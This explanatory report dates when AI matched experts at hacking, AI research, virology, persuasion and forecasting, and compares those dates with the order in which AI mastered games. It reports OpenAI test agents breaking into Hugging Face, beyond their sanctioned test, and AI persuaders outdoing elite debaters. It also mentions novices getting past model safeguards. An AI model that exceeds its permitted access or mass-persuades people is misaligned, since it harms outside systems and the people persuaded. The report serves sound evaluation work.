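AI matched experts at parts of both hacking and AI research between 2024 and 2026, earlier than the pattern in games would suggest. By that pattern, AI should match experts at hacking late, because an attacker cannot see most of the target network, may face defenders who respond, and can type almost anything at each step. It should match them at AI research even later, because a project can last for months and the choice of experiments is open-ended.

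Neither hacking nor AI research has a definite number of positions to count, so this prediction rests on the tasks' features. It can still be tested roughly against the dates when AI overtook humans at games. If it is right, AI should match experts at both tasks only after it overtook humans at Stratego, in 2025, and perhaps only after it overtakes them at StarCraft, where no program has clearly beaten the best players.

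### Self-contained hacking tasks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has one of the longest records of their hacking ability. In early 2024, models completed just over 10% of its apprentice-level tasks on average, and by late 2025 they completed 50%. In 2025, AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience.

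AISI also rates each task by how long a human expert would need. It timed experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, if limited to 2.5 million tokens per task.

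In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, going from 16 minutes to eight hours would take about five doublings, or 23 months, so models would have reached eight hours in about August 2027. Claude Mythos Preview reached it in spring 2026. AISI had six tasks that take experts eight to twelve hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

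Six tasks are a small sample, and AISI had timed only a few people on them. But the firm Lyptus Research found a similar pace when it compared AI with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of tasks AI could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. The best models of early 2026 completed about half of the tasks that take experts three hours.

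Capture-the-flag contests, in which teams solve security puzzles to find hidden text, allow a more direct comparison with people. Palisade Research, a non-profit, ran AI tracks at two of these events in 2025. The best AI teams finished in the top 5% of about 400 teams at one and the top 10% of about 8,000 at the other. Most of the human competitors were presumably well below the level of a leading professional.

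DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested a different skill in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and fix flaws in widely used software without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and fixed 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The systems did not compete against people, so the contest does not show whether they were better than experts.

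### From finding a flaw to completing an operation

Finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. An intruder usually has to complete a long series of steps to reach anything valuable, so small error rates add up, as they do in long games. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps. Without retries, completing it 60% of the time would require a success rate of about 98.4% per step. Models can often retry a failed step, so the actual requirement is lower.

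The table shows how often models completed three of AISI's ranges. The first two start after the attacker has gained a foothold in the network.

| Range | Type of network | Model | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts |
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended | Claude Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | Small, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts |
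| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted route | GPT-6 Astra | Every completed run |
| Zero Energy | Stronger security, no planted route | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 attempts |

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026. AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the designers of the hardest one did not deliberately leave a way in, so the models had to find routes nobody had planned.

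Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the model's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Twelve successes in twelve attempts do not prove that it always succeeds, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would do that well about one time in twenty. Even so, the change from GPT-5.6 Sol was abrupt. Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), an AFP story, reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard.

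### How close are the tests to a real attack?

The main objection to these results is that the tests are easier than attacks on real companies. Zero Energy had no security team watching for intruders, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. In a real network, defenders might notice an attack during those five hours and stop it. After its spring tests, AISI said it was adding active defences to its ranges, which would directly test whether such attacks can be detected and stopped.

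AISI also switched off the safeguards that normally make a model refuse to help with hacking, so the result is weak evidence of what a member of the public could do with the released version. The protection from these safeguards may be temporary, because people who download an open-weight model can remove them. AISI found that the best open-weight model of June 2026 was four to seven months behind the leading closed models at hacking. GPT-6 Astra appeared by September 2026, so if that gap holds, an open-weight model could match it in early 2027.

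In a two-week trial, AISI staff used several models to look for security flaws in a test copy of the institute's own research platform. They found several real ones, including a flaw in the cloud setup that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The trial shows that models can help people find flaws in a system that professionals had already secured, but not what a model could do alone.

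A more worrying case happened by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and found that about 700 agents had taken part. The break-in shows that AI agents can hack real systems as well as simulated ones, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate, and most attackers could not run 700 agents at once.

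AI has therefore matched experts at self-contained hacking tasks that take up to about twelve hours, and can complete a whole operation against a simulated network with no active defenders. AISI's results don't show whether AI can match an expert team against defenders who respond. Even without that evidence, the National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

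### Experiments with a clear score

AI first outscored experts at some AI research tasks in 2024, when both had only a short time to work. METR's RE-Bench, published that November, compared AI agents with 61 human experts on seven research-engineering problems, such as making a program run faster or training a model to a lower error rate. When each attempt was limited to two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. At eight hours the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours in total, divided among several attempts, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

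RE-Bench tested programming and research judgement together, so it could not show which was responsible for a good or bad score. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two. The person or model being tested chooses experiments and interprets the results, but a separate AI, the same one in every run, writes the code and carries out the experiments. The eight tasks cover topics such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. Each attempt can use one high-end graphics processor for up to 40 hours.

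Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard. Jaffe and Sherburn then measured how much computing a model needed to match a given score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach that score and the model took 20, the model was twice as efficient.

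| Model | Efficiency compared with the best expert attempt |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.03 |
| o1 | 0.07 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | About 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it was probably better than the best experts, though perhaps only slightly. The interval for Fable 5.1 includes 1, so it may have been no better than they were. Both models refused one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn left that task out of the models' scores. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for cheating and found none in the submissions that the newest models chose as their final answers.

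The models were also much cheaper, with an Opus 5.5 attempt costing $282 on average, including computing, compared with $9,123 for an expert. But while the models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, their final score relative to the expert's, ignoring how long it took, has doubled only about every 15 months. This is probably because scores rise quickly at first and then level off, so a small improvement in the final score can correspond to a large saving in computing.

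The weakness that RE-Bench found in long attempts has shrunk but remains. After the first 30 hours, GPT-5 improved its answer in 21% of runs and Fable 5.1 in 43%. Experts are also still better at telling real improvements from luck. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, while the experts with the strongest attempts began by repeating one to measure how much the score varied, then ignored any gain smaller than that variation.

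Jaffe and Sherburn used a model to classify 540 of the AI models' final submissions, and it found no truly new component in any of them. None of the human submissions had one either. About 72% of them combined existing methods, 20% tuned a standard one and 8% changed part of one. AI systems that do research are often criticized for only adjusting known methods, but this result may reflect the tasks, or the 40-hour limit, more than a difference between AI and people.

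### What happens without a clear score?

TasteVal has the same problem as the cyber ranges, because its tasks are tidier than real research. Scoring an answer usually takes less than ten minutes, and the score is a reliable guide to success. In real projects, researchers often have to decide for themselves what counts as progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by hiding the scoring method from the models in four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the expert's efficiency to 0.54 times, and the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. This suggests a clear score accounts for about half of a model's efficiency, but with only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The comparison was also unfair to the models, because the experts had been able to see their scores and would probably have done worse without them.

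TasteVal also gives participants the problem to work on, although choosing a worthwhile problem is a large part of research. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested something closer to that skill by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asking which was better. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model was only about a third of the way from guessing to human performance. However, the test measures agreement with researchers' opinions, so a model could be marked wrong for picking the proposal that would have worked.

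### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Figures from real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. The table groups the tasks by OpenAI's estimate of how long a person would need, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
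|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

By October the agents were doing better on the longer tasks than they had on the shorter ones in March. But they still failed more than half of the shorter tasks, so they had not matched OpenAI's researchers at this work overall. The figures may also overstate the agents' ability, since researchers can keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail.

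The kind of task affected success more than its length did. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. That gap of 54 percentage points is about five times the gap between the two time bands in October. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

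### METR's assessment of Anthropic

If AI were doing much of a company's research, the company's models should also improve faster. METR staff looked for such a speedup at Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

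The estimate comes mainly from an index that combines the models' scores on many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the measured increase at 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers, perhaps because the index had understated Anthropic's earlier progress.

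METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The public cannot fully check this judgement because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also points out that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. It may therefore be less informative about messier work.

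To double the overall pace, AI would have to make researchers much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) gives a rough calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

1. Models improve because companies use more computing power to train them and because researchers find better methods. If only the second part speeds up, methods must improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times, because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
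2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of computing power grows no faster than before, the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the pace takes still more work. Cotra's final guess is about ten times.

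Anthropic staff informally reported a similar speed-up of about 12 times, but this is weak support because people judge their own speed-up poorly. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey in May, partly for that reason. The calculation is also sensitive to its starting point. If the true acceleration is 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give a speed-up in researchers' work of only about three times.

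AI could speed up research tenfold without matching researchers at everything. For example, research would go ten times as fast if AI did nine-tenths of the work instantly and people still had to do the rest at their usual speed. METR's assessment is therefore good evidence that AI now does a large share of the work at Anthropic, but weaker evidence of how AI compares with experts on any particular part.

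The assessment surprised some specialists, partly because outsiders could not see Anthropic's unreleased models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that, based on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in spring 2026 and then continued at its old rate.

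### Did AI match experts in the predicted order?

The next table puts parts of hacking and AI research beside two games, in order of date.

| Task | When AI matched or passed experts |
|---|---|
| AI research problems with a two-hour limit | 2024 |
| Stratego | 2025 |
| Self-contained hacking tasks of up to twelve hours | Spring 2026 |
| Taking over a simulated network with no active defenders | By September 2026, though no human team set the standard |
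| Designing AI experiments with a clear score | About September 2026 |
| Two-to-four-hour research tasks at OpenAI | Not by October 2026 |
| Judging which AI safety research is worth doing | Not by August 2026 |
| StarCraft, against the best players | No clear result |

The prediction was right in one respect. The parts of AI research where AI has not yet matched experts are mostly longer or more open-ended, and AI matched experts at long hacking tasks before it matched them in AI research as a whole.

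The dates fit much less well. AI passed experts at short research problems before it passed them at Stratego or expert-level hacking, although AI research was supposed to come last. AI matched experts at long hacking tasks and at designing experiments only about six months apart, compared with nearly 20 years between Deep Blue's win at chess and AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol. StarCraft has a fixed set of rules and moves, yet AI has still not clearly beaten its best players. DeepMind stopped trying in 2019, while AI companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models' programming, which both hacking and AI research require.

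As with Othello, the dates also depend on when someone ran a suitable test. This problem is growing as models become too capable for existing tests. AISI could no longer calculate a task length for the best models without limiting how many tokens they used, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

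## When did AI match experts in biology, persuasion and forecasting?

AI outscored virologists on a written test by April 2025, outperformed expert persuaders in text conversations around the end of 2025, and matched professional forecasters in 2026. But in a laboratory trial in 2025, novices with AI did no better than novices without it. About 85% of AI's persuasive effect was also gone when researchers asked the same people again, mostly ten months later.

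Going by the pattern in games, AI should match experts early on written exams, which have no hidden information and no opponent. It should match them late in forecasting, persuasion and laboratory work. A forecaster cannot see most of what will decide an event, and a persuader cannot see what a listener believes. In laboratory work, much of what happens in an experiment is out of sight, and there is no fixed list of moves.

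### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues introduced in 2025, measures the ability to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and 172 of its 279 questions need images. Each question lists between four and ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Someone guessing at random on a five-statement question would be right one time in 32.

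The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. They averaged about 22% overall and 21.1% on the text-only questions, so the images probably did not make the test harder for them. Götting and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and METR notes that it beat 94% of the virologists on questions in their own specialties.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), people with little or no biology background took the same test. They scored 5.1% with only the internet and 27.7% when they could also use AI models, slightly above the experts. Only ten people took the written tests, though each answered some questions with AI and others without.

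The scoring rule makes the differences look larger than they are. The table's last column shows how often someone would have to judge a single statement correctly to get each score, assuming every question had five statements and the judgements were independent.

| Who answered | Questions right | Implied accuracy per statement |
|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% | 55% |
| Virologists | 22.2% | 74% |
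| Novices with AI and the internet | 27.7% | 77% |
| o3 alone | 43.8% | 85% |

On this reading, o3 outscored the virologists by 11 percentage points per statement, which was enough to double the score. Novices with AI did much worse than o3 alone, probably because they sometimes overruled correct answers or asked for help badly. Zhang and colleagues found the same thing on most of the tests for which they had both scores. They also report that 89.6% of participants with AI showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

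Experts had expected AI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). Most predicted that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, then tested o3 and found that it had already reached that level by April 2025.

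The respondents' forecasts were therefore off by at least five years, on a question they considered important. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team.

A forecast based on game size would have been too early for virology. Measured by the number of possible answer sheets, a 100-question multiple-choice exam falls between chess and shogi in size, and programs had overtaken people at both games by 2017. AI did not match virologists until 2025. A game program can learn everything it needs from the rules, but a virology exam requires knowledge from experiments, which AI could use only once language models had learned to draw on written science.

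### Novices in a laboratory

An AI model that scores well on written biology tests might not help people do laboratory work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helped 153 people who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The AI models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and had their safety filters switched off.

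Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). This is only weak evidence that AI makes no difference, because so few people in either group succeeded. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial with success rates this low would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

The partial results slightly favour AI. The AI group had a higher success rate in four of the five tasks, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). A small benefit is therefore plausible and a very large one is unlikely, at least with mid-2025 models.

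The forecasts for this trial were wrong in the opposite direction from those for the written test. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people beforehand how many novices would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Median forecast | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
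| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' predictions were furthest from the result, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is for beginners. But the groups were small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

There are two explanations for the gap between the written test and the laboratory. One is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words. This fits with both groups of participants naming YouTube, where they could watch someone do the work, as their most helpful resource. The other explanation is that the AI gave bad advice.

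Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found evidence of bad advice in the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that people could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as getting this step right, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them started the lab work with a plan that could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was about 41% instead of 21% (12 of 56). Some of the people with bad plans might have failed anyway, so 41% could be too high.

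Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. A repeat of the trial might so find a larger benefit, but there seems to be no published laboratory trial with 2026 models. After learning the 2025 result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat, and 11% in one in 2030.

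Professional scientists seem to have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

In 2025, AI matched experts at answering questions about virology experiments, but its benefit to beginners doing the experiments was too small for a laboratory trial to detect that summer. The pattern in games correctly predicts that AI would match experts at the written work first. The trial does not show when AI matches experts at the physical work, because it tested beginners and did not compare them with virologists.

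### Diplomacy, the game closest to persuasion

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. Before each turn they negotiate in private, where promises aren't binding, then write down their moves in secret and reveal them together. DeepMind researchers estimated in 2020 that the game tree has about 10^900 end points without counting the messages, compared with 10^535 for Stratego. By this measure, AI should reach a high level at Diplomacy later than at Stratego.

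It reached a high level at about the same time. Meta's program CICERO did so in 2022, the year in which DeepNash reached expert level at Stratego. CICERO learned to write messages from about 40,000 online games between people, but a language model trained only on those games would make promises that had nothing to do with its moves. Meta's team, which included Noam Brown, one of the creators of Libratus, therefore joined the language model to a planning program. The two worked together in four steps:

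1. CICERO predicted what each player would do, given the board and the conversations so far.
2. The planning program looked for moves that would do well against those predictions. It penalised moves that people would be unlikely to make, since its human partners might not understand or cooperate with them.
3. The language model wrote a message to fit the plan. It received the moves CICERO intended to make and the moves it expected from the person it was writing to.
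4. Filters removed messages that made no sense, contradicted the plan or gave away too much.

CICERO played 40 games against 82 people in an online league between August and October 2022. It averaged 25.8% of the points, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents; an equal share among seven players would be 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than one game. This is a strong result, but the league was not a world championship, and each negotiation lasted only five minutes.

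Meta's results for Diplomacy without messages suggest that negotiation was harder for AI than choosing moves. In a 200-game tournament with 62 people, two versions of another program, Diplodocus, had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about CICERO, based on two dozen games against people. CICERO consistently outplayed them, but it was poor at deceiving and persuading them, and won mainly through better moves.

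*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) describes software that lets any general-purpose language model play full Diplomacy without special training, but it compares the models with one another, so it gives no date for overtaking people. Diplomacy therefore provides little evidence of when AI became good at persuasion.

### Experiments on persuasion

Two experiments published in 2025 compared AI with ordinary people. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, by Salvi and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 900 participants held short online debates with either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 knew facts such as its opponent's age and politics, it was more persuasive than a person in 64.4% of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, it was not clearly more persuasive.

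Schoenegger and colleagues ran a quiz with 1,242 participants for *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who could earn a bonus, tried to steer each quiz-taker towards a right or wrong answer. Quiz-takers followed the AI about 68% of the time and the human persuaders about 60%.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, then tested what makes an AI persuasive, with 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Extra training for persuasion increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. Both mattered more than tailoring the message to the listener or using a larger model, which suggests Salvi's result depended partly on how GPT-4 was used. The methods that made models more persuasive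 also made them less accurate.

None of these experiments included experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) did include them, in a study of 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 listeners. In the main experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table shows how many more points each kind of persuader moved listeners than the control conversation did.

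| Human persuaders | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. To prepare for the second round, 43 of them practised against the AI and saw what it would have said at each point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

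The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The limits cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds, whether or not the claims were true.

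As in the dispute over AlphaStar's speed, the result with limits tests skill more fairly, but the unrestricted result better indicates the danger from mass persuasion.

AI was also better than professional fundraisers at persuading people to donate to charity. In a separate experiment, listeners could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, the fundraisers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The fundraisers came from a company that had collected for the same charity for seven years.

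### How to measure a lasting change of mind

Just after a conversation, people may say they agree only because they are being polite or have not yet thought of the counterarguments. To test whether a change lasts, researchers ask the same people again months later. Opinions also drift for other reasons, so researchers compare the answers with a control group's. If agreement has risen five points since before the conversation among people who talked to the AI, and three points in the control group, the lasting effect is two points. Researchers also have to check who replies, because the effect would look too large if people who had changed their minds were more likely to respond.

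Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted their listeners in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, and 2,782 rated the proposals again. People who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as people who had talked to a human.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points | 0.4 to 3.3 |
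| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points | −1.1 to 1.9 |

AI kept a lead of only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Listeners in the donation experiment had a new chance to give about four and a half months later, and by then neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on donations.

The results also come from paid volunteers who agreed to a long conversation with a stranger. Outside a study, most people would stop reading much sooner, and a friend or a doctor might persuade them better than either a debater or an AI. But an AI can hold millions of conversations at once and return to the same person many times, and the experiments did not measure the effect of repeated conversations.

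The results for persuasion therefore also differ between immediate and lasting effects. Judging by the follow-up dates, AI overtook experts in about November 2025 at changing what people say right after a text conversation, much sooner than the pattern in games would suggest. AI is also ahead in lasting persuasion, but the experts' effect there was too small to detect, so that lead means much less.

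### Forecasting world events

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because people and programs can answer the same questions and be scored against what happens. The forecasting website Metaculus runs contests on questions such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions. The bots are programs that search for news and use language models to estimate probabilities, and Metaculus hides the professionals' answers from them. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast is the median of its members' forecasts.

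The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened. On a yes-or-no question it is

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the professionals give an event a 60% chance, the bots give it 49%, and it happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.49/0.60), or about −20. Their average score in the second quarter of 2025 was also about −20. The table gives the average scores from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

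| Season | Bots' average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935), so the result is a statistical tie, though the teams may still not be equally good. The 95% interval for the spring result, from −4.87 to 2.37, rules out a gap close to the 20 points of a year earlier.

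Extending the earlier scores would not have predicted the tie. A straight line through the first four seasons has the bots falling another 3.5 points behind each season. The scores were noisy enough that the true gap might have been constant, but nothing in them suggested it was about to close. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* describes a podcast in which the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen, whose estimate proved much closer, expected one or two.

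The best individual forecasters were still ahead in the summer, when four of the ten professionals beat every bot, compared with nine in the spring. Most bots were much weaker than the top ten bots, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

Other contests give similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July 2026 that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy. That comparison is less direct because the superforecasters had last answered questions in 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate from their results. De Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots, and that bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville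 works with a company that makes forecasting bots, but had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

Forecasting fits the pattern for hidden-information games fairly well. A forecaster sees only a little of what will decide an event, and AI matched professional forecasters about a year after it overtook people at Stratego. But forecasting is easier than poker or Stratego in that the outcome rarely depends on the forecast, so a bot has no opponent to deceive and doesn't need to randomise its answers.

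The dates for virology and persuasion are less certain than the one for forecasting, where Metaculus recorded bots losing to humans for several seasons before they caught up. AI was already ahead when results came out for the Virology Capabilities Test and for the first large experiment comparing current language models with expert persuaders, so it may have caught up earlier. Going by these results, AI reached expert level at all three within about a year, from April 2025 to spring 2026, a much shorter span than the one between its victories at chess and Go.

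## Which features of a task predict the order better than size?

The time a task takes a skilled person fits the order in which AI has recently gained dangerous capabilities fairly well. Size can't be used to order these capabilities because nobody can say how large a dangerous task is. Laboratory virology, where AI has helped least, also differs from the tasks AI can do in text because it requires physical work. Neither feature explains the order in which AI overtook people at games, and there are too few cases to be confident about either.

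### Dates from company safety policies

Many researchers, using different tests, made the comparisons with experts in the last two sections. Company safety policies provide a second set of dates. Anthropic and OpenAI each define levels of dangerous capability in advance and commit to stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI calls its two upper levels High and Critical.

| Date | Company and model | Level | Basis |
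|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Stronger biology safeguards | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | High in biology | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in hacking | Precaution |
| September 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Critical in hacking | Test results |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | AI doubling the pace of AI progress | Expected progress |
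| 17 November 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra | High in AI self-improvement | Assessment of the model |

The dates suggest that biology came first, then hacking, then AI research, but the early dates may be too early. Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed the new protections when it switched them on. OpenAI defines High biological capability as being able to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and its *ChatGPT agent system card* reports no definitive evidence that the system could do this.

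OpenAI was equally unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking ability, although it had a trend in test scores to consider. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that scores on a capture-the-flag test rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November, and that OpenAI then began planning as if every new model might reach "High" cybersecurity risk.

The date for AI research may instead be too late. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic based the decision in its 10 November filing on expected models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Yet METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed an early-warning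 threshold in July. The 18 months between Anthropic's biology and AI research dates could therefore overstate the real gap.

The thresholds also change, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated versions for both AI research and biological weapons. The evidence can be thin too. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had become too easy for models by February 2026, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

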